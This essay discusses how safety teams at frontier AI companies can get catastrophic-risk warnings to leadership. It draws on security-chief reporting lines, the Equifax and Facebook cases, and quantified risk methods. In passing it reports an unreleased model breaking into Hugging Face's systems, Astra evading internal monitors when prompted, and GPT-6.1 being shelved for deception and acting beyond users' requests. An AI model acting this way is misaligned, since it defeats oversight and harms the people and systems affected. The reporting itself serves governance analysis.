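# How safety teams inside AI companies can get catastrophic risks heard by leadership

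## Who decides about catastrophic risk in an AI company, and what being heard means

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has a safety team that tests new models for serious dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership (the chief executive, other top executives and the board of directors) decides whether to release a model, and is also responsible for revenue and for competing with rival companies. Because the safety team can only make recommendations, it may correctly identify a danger and still be unable to reduce it.

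Other professions have had this arrangement for longer. Corporate security chiefs have warned executives about break-ins since the mid-1990s, bank risk officers warn about losses that traders would rather not discuss, and spaceflight engineers have argued against launches. These professions have far more cases on record than AI companies, which have only a few years of them.

### What counts as catastrophic

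California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. In these frameworks, companies set their own rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards.

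OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 in response to the California law. The framework covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The law's definition also counts serious injuries, but it covers only three routes to harm: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

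OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older document that the company still calls the foundation of its approach, sets a much higher threshold than California law. It defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model-assisted attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under California law but would fall below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI says a high threshold keeps attention on the worst risks. The legal threshold is a more useful minimum, so catastrophic risk here means anything from that threshold up to human extinction.

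### From a test result to a release

In the first days of August 2026, OpenAI staff were testing how well an unreleased model, Astra, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of danger, High and Critical. A High model makes existing kinds of attack easier to carry out or scale up, and OpenAI may not release it without adequate safeguards. A Critical model opens a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. For cyberattacks, a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance.

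OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, with scores set in advance that signal a model may have crossed a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies, then check those results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that those flaws were in Astra's training data, so they assembled 20 newer ones from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-led assessment, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer once the browser opened a web page file.

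Accounts differ on who at OpenAI does such testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

The testers' results go into a Capabilities Report, which is sent to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The Safeguards Report sets out how harm could occur, the defence against each possibility, and the remaining risk. After reviewing both reports, the group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes better ones. Under the framework, it must try to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

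The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Executives also appoint the group's members and chair, and they can decide without the group, which under the framework cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs this committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The directors therefore normally learn of a danger from the executives they oversee. An employee who suspects a breach of the framework can report it through a separate internal channel, and can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

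Astra passed through this chain in about four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and limits, and whose results could block OpenAI's own staff from using the model. On 1 September the company confirmed the Critical rating and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Part of its evidence was a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.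 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) conceded that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try.

None of the three posts mentions the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI writes "we" throughout, so outsiders cannot tell from the posts whether the group and the executives agreed, or what the board committee did. It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own framework. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It then held back some training runs, continued with smaller ones under stricter controls, and announced a rewrite of the framework on 18 August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging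 Face breach*. One could argue that the controls of 7 August were the specification OpenAI had promised. Under the framework, the executives who decide on release also make that judgement.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind arrange the last steps differently. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2), the chief executive decides with a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make the policy work. If they decide to proceed, they must tell the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework gives the decision to internal governance bodies. Once a model has reached a danger threshold, it can't be generally released until one of these bodies accepts a written argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. In all three companies, the people who run the tests advise on the decision but don't make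 it.

### Four tests of being heard

Being heard can mean anything from getting a polite meeting to getting a product cancelled. Four tests help separate these meanings: whether leaders receive the warning, whether they understand it, whether it changes a decision, and whether that change lasts.

A warning gets through when it reaches someone with the authority to act, before the decision is made and with its content intact. If a finding loses its main caveat between the testers' report and a board briefing, it has not gotten through, even if every meeting took place on schedule.

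Leaders have understood a warning when they can explain for themselves what might happen, how likely it is and what it would take to prevent it. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If anyone had warned OpenAI's leaders beforehand, they had not understood the warning in this sense.

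The third test requires comparing what leaders did with what they would have done anyway, which is often hard. Astra's delay followed both the alarming test results and the Hugging Face break-in, so nobody outside the company can say how much the results would have achieved alone. The next model is a clearer case. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but objected that such a choice should not rest with a private company at all.

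A change lasts if it still holds at the next deadline and after the person who argued for it has left. After the break-in, OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its most capable models. This requires roughly 20% extra computing, which may be hard to justify once memory of the break-in fades. The Preparedness Framework already lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first determine that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, then admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

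Leaders who fail the third test have not always made a mistake. Safety teams can be wrong, and a chief executive may understand a warning and reject it for good reasons. A company eventually learns from experience who had the better judgement about an ordinary risk, but it cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out, so it matters whether leaders understood the warning before they rejected it.

### The security chief

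Citicorp, the American bank, created the first chief information security officer post after Russian hackers broke into its systems. Puetz's *C-Suite Shuffle* dates Steve Katz's appointment to 1994; other accounts give 1995. Katz says the bank offered him an executive title and a blank cheque to build the best information security department in the world. In the profession's first case, then, leaders listened and gave generous support after the damage was done.

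A security chief is responsible for protecting a company's systems and data, which includes finding weaknesses, setting access rules, leading the response to break-ins and telling executives which risks remain. Few of Katz's successors got his terms. Until the late 2000s, most came up through the IT department and reported to the chief information officer, with no duty to report to the board. The chief information officer's job was to bring in new technology as quickly and cheaply as possible. New technology brings new risks, and reducing them takes time and money, so security chiefs were, in Puetz's words, "conflicted about impeding the efforts of the person signing their checks".

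The safety lead of an AI company, the most senior person whose main job is safety, is in much the same position. Both run a cost centre, a department that spends money and brings none in. Both warn about rare losses, so their budgets look wasted in a good year, and both ask for delay in companies that reward speed. The most obvious difference is that executives have seen many data breaches and no AI catastrophe.

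### Why bad news stalls on the way up

A risk can't move up a chain of decision unless someone reports it. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken used the term "organisational silence" for a common pattern in which many employees know about a problem but don't tell those above them. They looked for the cause more in managers than in timid staff. Managers dislike negative feedback, and many hold unspoken beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers centralise decisions, build few channels for upward feedback and react badly to dissent. Employees talk to each other and come to share a belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous.

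The article was theoretical and reported no data, but in 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason they gave was fear that others would think badly of them. The sample is small, but a chief executive who hears no bad news from the safety team should not conclude that there is none.

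In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford described how managers who want to speak up can get leaders' attention. They argued that far more issues compete for that attention than leaders can take up, so even an important issue needs someone in middle management to sell it. The seller chooses how to describe the problem, what to bundle it with, whether to raise it privately or in front of others, and whether to go alone or with allies. Sellers also risk their reputations, because a manager who pushes an issue that goes nowhere has less credibility when raising the next one. Dutton and Ashford offered these ideas as propositions for others to test. The reputational risk is especially relevant to safety leads, because a year after they warn about a rare event, it usually won't have happened, and the warning may make them less credible.

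People who have worked on the problem hold five main views about the remedy. Some give priority to letting a safety lead speak to the board without a manager's permission or editing, because a chain of managers would soften the warnings. Others want safety teams to estimate the probability and size of a loss, because executives judge most other requests for money that way. A third group prefers scenarios and exercises, arguing that leaders take a danger seriously once they have had to make decisions in a simulation of it. More pessimistic observers think that leaders act only after an incident, so a safety team does best to have its proposals ready beforehand. Others no longer rely on persuasion from inside and look to regulators, courts, journalists and the public, with whistleblower law to protect employees who go to them.

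## The case for a direct line to the chief executive and the board

Advocates of direct access think a safety lead's position in the company largely determines whether leaders listen. However good the evidence, a chief executive can't act on a warning that a manager further down didn't pass on. Advocates therefore want the safety lead to report straight to the chief executive and to have free access to the board. Security chiefs have argued about the same proposal for years, and companies have tried enough different arrangements to provide some evidence.

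### What happens to a warning on the way up

Every manager between the person who finds a danger and the chief executive has to decide what to pass on. Managers get little time with their own bosses, so they shorten reports, leave out caveats and hold back problems they hope to fix themselves. They may do this in good faith, but each additional manager is another point at which a warning can be lost. Suppose each manager passes on a serious warning 70% of the time. With one manager in between, 70% of warnings reach the chief executive. With two, 49% do (0.7 × 0.7), and with three, 34% do. Three managers would each have to pass on 89% of warnings to match one manager who passes on 70%.

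The example assumes that managers decide independently of each other, which may be wrong. If 70% of warnings are so plainly serious that every manager passes them on, and the other 30% are so embarrassing that no manager would, then a chain of three managers blocks no more warnings than one manager does. Managers also stop false alarms, and a chief executive who heard every worry in the company would struggle to pick out the important ones. But warnings about catastrophic AI risk are nearly always uncertain, and the multiplication is most realistic for uncertain warnings because each new reader can find a new reason to doubt them.

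Some managers also have a motive to hold a warning back. In CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026), the consultant and former federal prosecutor Brian Levine compares a chief information security officer (CISO) who reports to the chief information officer to a fire marshal whose boss earns a bonus for cutting the number of sprinklers. Zach Lewis, the CISO of a university in St. Louis, says that installing a security update can mean taking a system offline, which a chief information officer whose bonus depends on keeping systems running might refuse to do. If one of the three managers in the illustration has a motive like this and passes on only 40% of warnings, the share that arrives falls from 34% to about 20%.

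Such a boss can also affect what the security chief dares to write in the first place. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Can the CISO Reporting Line Reveal Intel on Data Breach Causation?*, an investigator with more than ten years' experience of breaches argues that a chief information officer who manages the security chief controls which rules the security chief can apply. The investigator adds that challenging one's own manager is "more than a bit awkward". When a company won't explain how a breach happened, the investigator looks at whom the security chief reports to. Morrison and Milliken described the same silence among ordinary employees, but here it affects someone whose job is to speak up.

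### Where security chiefs report now

Most security chiefs still work under the technology executives whose systems they are supposed to protect. *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026) describes a survey of 662 security chiefs that the research firm IANS and the recruiters Artico Search ran between April and November 2025. In the survey, 64% reported to IT leaders and 36% to business leaders such as the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the general counsel. Only 11% reported to the chief executive, according to the fuller breakdown in CSO Online.

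Reporting lines were similar ten years earlier. *Only 1 in 7 security chiefs report to the CEO* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) described a worldwide survey by the professional association ISACA and the organisers of the RSA security conference. In that survey, 63% of security chiefs reported to the chief information officer, 14% to the chief executive and 7% to the board. On these figures, direct reporting to the chief executive has not grown and may have shrunk. However, the two surveys reached different people, and the newer figure of 64% includes chiefs who report to a chief technology officer, so the share reporting to a chief information officer alone may have fallen.

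Other counts put fewer security chiefs under the chief information officer. In Material Incidents' *No. 12*, an analysis of American companies' annual filings put the share at nearly 40%. The investment firm YL Ventures interviewed 50 cybersecurity executives and put it at one in four (reported in Fortune, 2024). Anyone who quotes a single percentage for the whole profession should say which companies it covers.

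More security chiefs at large companies now hold executive titles, but such a title does not necessarily bring them closer to the chief executive, especially at large companies, which have the most data to lose. Among large companies in the IANS and Artico survey, the share of security chiefs with an executive-level title rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) draws on the previous year's survey, in which 35% of executive-level security chiefs at companies with revenue of up to $1 billion reported to the chief executive, compared with only 12% at larger companies. Of the security chiefs at large companies who held only a director's title, 3% reported to the chief executive, and more than a third had at least three layers of management between them and the top executives.

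### Whether the reporting line affects losses

In 2014, soon after a large data breach, the retailer Target hired a new security chief and had him report to the chief information officer. Several security experts objected to this arrangement. The analyst John Pescatore replied that it had "zero real-world correlation" with the quality of a company's security.

CSO Online's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014) responded to Pescatore with data from a security survey of more than 9,000 people worldwide, run by the accounting firm PwC and the magazines CSO and CIO. Organisations where the security chief reported to the chief information officer had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those where the security chief reported to the chief executive. Losses were also lower where the security chief reported to the board, the finance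 chief or almost any other senior executive than under the chief information officer, and the previous year's survey had pointed in the same direction.

These are large differences in a large sample, so Pescatore was wrong to say there was no correlation. The cause is harder to establish. Companies that care about security may give the security chief a senior post and also install updates faster, hire more staff and train employees better. They would suffer less even if the reporting line made no difference.

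Company size could also explain much of the gap. Small companies are more likely to have a security chief who reports to the chief executive, and they have less money to lose. In an invented example with equal numbers of small and large companies, small ones lose $1 million a year and large ones lose $3 million, whoever the security chief reports to. If 35% of the small companies and 12% of the large ones have a direct line to the chief executive, as in the IANS figures, companies with a direct line lose $1.51 million on average and the others lose $2.15 million. The others lose 42% more even though the reporting line has no effect. CSO Online's article mentions no adjustment for size, and without one the 46% gap is weak evidence that a direct line reduces losses.

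The bias can also make senior reporting lines look less effective than they are. Companies often move the security chief to a more senior post after a breach of their own or at a competitor, so some of those with the best reporting lines have bad records. A more senior security chief may also find breaches that a junior one would have missed, which raises the company's count of known breaches.

Research on a related question shows how such correlations can mislead. Istari summarises a paper which found that firms that publicly disclose having a chief information officer are more likely to suffer a breach. A plausible explanation is that firms with a prominent chief information officer also have more computer systems worth attacking. The same paper found fewer breaches at firms whose chief information officers had a background in technology, longer experience in the job or a seat on another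 company's board. This supports the view that the person matters more than the position, but it may only reflect better-run firms hiring better executives.

TechTarget's *Why the ideal CISO reporting structure is highest level* adds that security is less successful when the security chief's boss does not report directly to the chief executive. Each extra layer of management may do damage, or well-run companies may have both better security and fewer layers. A more convincing study would follow companies that changed who the security chief reports to for an unrelated reason, such as a chief information officer's retirement, and compare them with similar companies that made no change. Until someone does this, the figures are consistent with direct access having a large benefit or none.

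### Equifax

Equifax, an American credit reporting company, had followed part of what reformers recommend by having its security chief, Susan Mauldin, report to the chief legal officer instead of the chief information officer. In 2017 attackers stole personal information about 148 million Americans from the company.

In December 2018, the Republican majority of the House Oversight Committee published the results of a 14-month investigation into the Equifax data breach. Investigators reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former employees directly involved with IT, according to the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). They concluded that the breach was "entirely preventable".

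The attackers got in through a consumer-facing system, using a flaw in the open-source software Apache Struts. Equifax knew about the flaw and had not fixed it. Crowell's *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach* (2018), a law firm's summary, explains why. Mauldin's staff wrote the security rules, but IT staff had to carry them out, and Mauldin had no direct authority over IT. The committee called this an "accountability gap". To get updates installed, the company relied on employees to come forward as the owners of particular computer systems. It had no complete list of those systems because it had turned down several requests to fund one. Equifax scanned for the flaw with two commercial tools, but both missed it. An intrusion detection system could have revealed the attack earlier, but it had not worked for 19 months because a certificate had expired. Staff found the attack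 once they renewed the certificate.

A commentary published by SANS, a security training organisation, blames the reporting line. About ten years before the breach, Equifax's security chief reported to the chief information officer, but the two clashed so badly that they couldn't work together, so the company put security under the legal department. According to the commentary, security and IT rarely talked to each other after that. On this view, Mauldin should have reported to the chief information officer, which is the arrangement that most advocates of direct access want to abolish.

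Equifax's experience seems to weaken Levine's advice that a security chief should report to the chief executive or the general counsel. Moving the post out of IT removed a conflict of interest, but it also separated security from the people who had to install the updates. Flavio Villanustre, a security chief at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, similarly warns in CSO Online that putting the security chief under the general counsel or finance chief could damage cooperation with IT and "could backfire".

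Equifax is a weaker argument against reporting to the chief executive. There was still a manager between Mauldin and the chief executive, who, unlike a chief legal officer, can order the IT department to decide who owns each system and can pay for the list. Equifax's chief executive might not have done so. The committee also found that the company put growth and acquisitions ahead of security, and better access alone would not have changed those priorities.

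### Facebook

Alex Stamos became Facebook's chief security officer in 2015. The next year, Facebook engineers noticed suspicious activity linked to Russia, an early sign of a campaign to disrupt the American presidential election. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, heard about the findings only nine months later, according to Axios' description of *An Ugly Truth* (2021), a book by Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang. Stamos gave them an eight-page handout that acknowledged Facebook had proof that a foreign government had tried to meddle in the election. They wanted to know why nobody had told them. Sandberg was also upset that Stamos had set up a special team to investigate without her knowledge, so managers may not have been the only cause of the delay.

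In September 2017 Stamos told members of the board that Facebook still had not contained the Russian operation. ITPro's *What's been going on with Facebook?* summarises a later article in which he wrote that he had described "a web of fake personae that we could confidently tie to Russia". The directors then questioned Zuckerberg and Sandberg sharply, and the New York Times investigation *Delay, Deny and Deflect* called the questioning humiliating. The next day Sandberg yelled "You threw us under the bus!" at Stamos in front of other executives. CyberScoop's *Facebook’s former security boss embarks on apology tour* reported that Stamos later confirmed she had yelled at him.

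The briefing succeeded in informing the directors. They heard an unflattering account from the person responsible for the investigation and understood it well enough to press the executives about it. It is much harder to tell whether the briefing changed what Facebook did. Stamos wrote that the company kept up a public strategy of "minimization and denial" until early 2018. By September 2017, the company was also under pressure from congressional and federal investigators, not only from the board.

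In March 2018 the New York Times reported that Stamos was leaving after internal clashes over Russian disinformation. *Facebook security chief changes role to focus on election fraud* (2018) reports his reply that his role had shifted to emerging risks and election security. A few days later he wrote a memo telling employees that the company had to pick sides when there were clear moral or humanitarian issues, according to *Facebook Must ‘Pick Sides’ When Confronting Moral Issues, Departing Security Chief Says* (Fleishman, 2018). He left Facebook that year. The exact reasons remain unclear, so we can't conclude that he lost his job because of the briefing. But a security chief whose honest briefing is followed by events like these has good reason to soften the next one, even with no manager there to edit it.

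People who use direct access therefore need some protection, which banks have tried to give their risk officers. Sandberg's complaint is also partly reasonable, because executives who first hear bad news in front of their directors will feel ambushed and may stop trusting the person who delivered it. A safety lead can avoid some of this by showing executives the briefing beforehand, as long as the executives have no power to change it.

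Stamos also admitted a problem that no reporting line could have fixed. Before the election, his team was looking for technically sophisticated attacks, and fighting organised propaganda "was nobody's job at Facebook".

### Trust and authority against the organisation chart

Many people in the security profession think reporting lines are the wrong thing to argue about. "Org charts matter far less than influence," Aaron Painter, the chief executive of the security company Nametag, told CSO Online. Painter thinks no reporting line will help a security chief unless colleagues bring the chief in early, listen, and let the chief shape how the business operates.

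A 2026 study of boards by IANS and Artico gives this view some support. According to AlbanyCEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026), boards now commonly set aside time for the security chief. But good oversight depends less on how often the chief reports than on how deep the discussion goes and how clear it is who has the right to decide what. Directors said they could see current risks well, but the updates tended to be routine and had little to do with strategy. A safety lead at an AI company could easily end up likewise with a regular slot to read out test scores and no discussion of what the company should do about them.

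I take it as settled by now that a direct line is not enough.

 

Its advocates reply that influence without a formal position lasts only as long as particular people get along. Executives can withdraw their trust at any time, and they are most likely to do so when the news is bad. A formal position also creates influence. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues that employees know who has power, so they don't take warnings seriously from a security chief several levels down and learn to work around that person. And when a board makes clear who can decide what, it is settling formal authority rather than trust.

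Even sceptics of a direct line tend to want some form of access. IANS says there is no single right reporting line and many arrangements can work if the security chief is at least partly independent. But it advises security chiefs to avoid any arrangement that stops them from raising a risk with whatever level of leadership can act on it, and to find a boss who mentors them rather than filtering what they say. Trust between the two may well be enough for ordinary business, but a formal right to speak matters for the rare warning that the boss would prefer not to pass on. Warnings about catastrophic risk are often of this kind because they can delay a product.

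The security chief can also report to IT for daily work and have a second, "dotted" line to the chief executive or the board. The IANS and Artico survey found that these secondary lines often matter at least as much as the main one. In the earlier illustration, three managers let 34% of warnings through. If the safety lead also has a separate route to the board that works 70% of the time, and the two routes fail independently, about 80% of warnings arrive by at least one of them. This arrangement keeps security close to the people who install the updates, which Equifax failed to do, but the safety lead could still face the kind of anger that Stamos met.

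### Who safety leads report to at AI companies

At least two managers stand between OpenAI's head of safety systems and the chief executive. Under the arrangement the company announced in July 2026, the safety teams report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, also reports to Glaese, according to WIRED. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, by the commentator aidatumpoint, points out that Glaese in turn reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Both managers are also responsible for research, so they have to weigh Jain's warnings against progress on the company's models.

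Chen told staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports critics' objection that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Security chiefs have had the same disagreement. Chen wants safety staff to be close to the people who build the models, and Equifax's security staff lacked that kind of closeness. The critics share Levine's worry about the fire marshal.

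Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a much shorter route, because no manager stands between the officer and the chief executive when they decide on a release. Staff who run the tests may still have to get their findings to the officer. At Google DeepMind, much depends on who sits on the governance bodies that decide and who presents the evidence to them.

A board can also make warnings easier to raise by appointing directors who understand AI risk. In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on new models, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models. He left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell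 whether a model might threaten the people who made it. When he joined the board, he wrote that there was a substantial risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, possibly very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Christiano already believes the danger is real, so Jain would not have to persuade him, and he knows which test results to ask for. But company leadership still briefs the committee on major releases, so he may not learn of a worrying result unless an executive mentions it or he thinks to ask.

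## The case for putting numbers on the risk

A safety lead who can speak to the board still has to tell the directors how serious a danger is. Safety leads usually do this with a word such as "high" or a red square on a chart. Advocates of quantified risk think neither is much use to directors, who decide by comparing quantities, such as the cost of a data centre and the revenue it might bring. A request for safety money or a month's delay competes with the directors' other priorities. If the safety lead gives a probability and a size of loss, with a range for each, the directors can compare the danger with the cost of reducing it.

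The FAIR Institute, which promotes the best-known method for quantifying cyber risk, holds that boards want to see their exposure to loss in financial terms. The institute has an obvious interest in that view, and even if it is right, that doesn't show that boards act on such figures.

### What a red square leaves out

The chart is usually a heat map, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Staff score each risk from 1 to 5 on both, and the colours run from green in one corner to red in the opposite one. ISACA's *Case Study* on Swisscom, a Swiss telecoms company, reports that security staff there found several faults in this approach. Nobody could say exactly what "red" or "high" meant, and the person scoring a risk might never have defined what the score measured.

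Even with clear definitions, a risk chart can hide large differences between risks. Suppose a company gives its top impact score to any loss above $10 million, a band that would include every catastrophic risk from AI. A 30% chance of losing $12 million and a 30% chance of losing $2 billion then fall in the same red square, although the average losses are $3.6 million and $600 million. A safeguard that cut the larger loss from $2 billion to $100 million would leave the risk in the same square, so a board that relied on the chart would see no reason to pay for it.

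In their 2016 book *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who writes about measurement, and the security executive Richard Seiersen proposed a replacement for the risk matrix. Actica Consulting's *how to measure anything in cybersecurity risk*, a set of slides on the book, describes three changes. The likelihood score becomes the probability that the event happens within a stated period. The impact score becomes a range of monetary losses that the estimator is 90% sure contains the true figure. A curve showing the chance of exceeding each loss replaces the grid. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cybersecurity Canon* quotes one of the book's examples, a 10% chance that a data breach leads to legal liability above $10 million.

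Hubbard and Seiersen also suggested why poor methods survive. According to a review by INFORMS (2016), they cited surveys in which many decision-makers chose methods that made them more confident without improving their performance, and then didn't measure how accurate their forecasts were. Numbers can also create false confidence, perhaps more than colour ratings do, but other people can check them. If events that a security team rated at 10% keep happening 30% of the time, the team was wrong, whereas it is hard to imagine an outcome that would prove a rating of "high" wrong.

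### How FAIR turns estimates into a curve

Jack Jones, a former security chief, devised Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". An analyst starts by choosing one scenario narrow enough that they can count how often it happens, such as criminals stealing customer records through phishing emails.

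The analyst then estimates how often someone will try this in a year and how likely each attempt is to cause a loss. That likelihood depends on how the attackers' skill compares with the strength of the defences. Multiplying the number of attempts by the likelihood gives the expected number of losses per year.

The analyst then estimates the size of the loss, which FAIR divides into six categories: lost productivity, the cost of responding, the cost of replacing what was damaged, fines and legal judgments, harm to the company's reputation, and lost competitive advantage. Some of these losses occur only if customers, regulators or investors react to the event, so the analyst estimates the probability of that reaction separately. The company bears all six kinds of loss, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm other people. A safety lead would therefore have to count deaths or damage to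 society instead, which is possible because FAIR allows units other than money.

Analysts normally enter each estimate as a range. The Open Group, which publishes a standard for FAIR analysis, tells them to value accuracy over precision and illustrates the difference with the wingspan of a Boeing 787. An estimate of exactly 107 feet is precise but wrong. A range of 1 to 1,000 feet is accurate, but it is too wide to use in designing a hangar. Analysts should make the range as narrow as the evidence allows, and they can stop once narrowing it further would not change the decision.

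Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so advocates of the method train them first. In a calibration exercise, experts give a 90% range for each of dozens of questions with known answers, then count how many ranges contain the correct answer. If an expert is well calibrated, about nine in ten will.

Finally, a computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks a value at random from each range, works out the total loss for one imaginary year, and repeats this thousands of times. If losses exceed $10 million in 8% of the imaginary years, the company has an 8% chance of losing more than $10 million in a year.

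A hypothetical online retailer worries about the theft of its customer records. Its security staff expect about four serious attempts a year and give each a 5% chance of success, so the chance of a theft in any one year is roughly 20%. They are 90% sure that a theft would cost between $1 million and $50 million. A real analysis would also use ranges for the number of attempts and their chance of success. If the costs follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for lopsided quantities like this, the median theft costs about $7 million and the average about $14 million, because rare but very large losses pull up the average.

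The staff have two proposals. Hardware login keys would cut each attempt's chance of success from 5% to 2%. Deleting old customer records would halve the cost of each theft but would not prevent any.

| | No change | Login keys | Deleting old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing more than $1 million in a year | 19% | 7.6% | 17% |
| Chance of losing more than $10 million | 7.7% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
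| Chance of losing more than $50 million | 1.0% | 0.40% | 0.26% |
| Average loss per year | $2.9 million | $1.1 million | $1.4 million |

The first three rows are points on the loss curve. Login keys would save the retailer about $1.7 million in an average year, so they are worth buying if they cost less than that. Deleting records saves a little less on average but protects better against the worst losses. If losing $50 million would bankrupt the retailer, the board might reasonably start with deleting records, which it could not have worked out from the averages alone. A safety lead at an AI company should also show directors the whole curve, because catastrophes are all at the far end of it.

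### Estimating what an AI model adds

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, sets out a similar method for harms that AI might cause. It begins by criticizing AI companies' safety frameworks for basing their thresholds on what a model can do. A model that does well on a hacking test might cause a lot of damage or very little, depending on how many criminals use it, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves.

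The researchers first choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they discard the implausible ones and keep a representative set of the rest. They split each scenario into four quantities: the number of groups that would try, the number of attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They usually divide the chance of success further into the steps an attacker has to complete.

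Then they estimate everything twice, first for a world without AI, using past incidents where there are any. For the second set of estimates, experts imagine that the attackers have an AI model that can reliably solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. The difference between the two sets is the model's "uplift", the risk it adds. A simulation combines the estimates, much as in FAIR.

Suppose, in a hypothetical case of misuse, that 50 groups each try twice a year to cause a particular kind of harm, and each success does $1 billion of damage. Without AI, 0.1% of attempts succeed, so the 100 attempts produce an average of 0.1 successes a year and an expected annual loss of $100 million. If an AI model raises the success rate to 0.3%, the expected loss rises to $300 million, and the chance of at least one success in a year rises from about 10% to 26%. The board can compare the extra $200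 million a year with the cost of safeguards.

A model can have this effect without any dramatic new ability. If an attempt requires three steps and each has a 10% chance of working, 0.1% of attempts succeed. If the model's help raises each chance to 14.4%, the success rate triples to 0.3%. A safety team that tested one step at a time could report three modest improvements without anyone noticing their combined effect.

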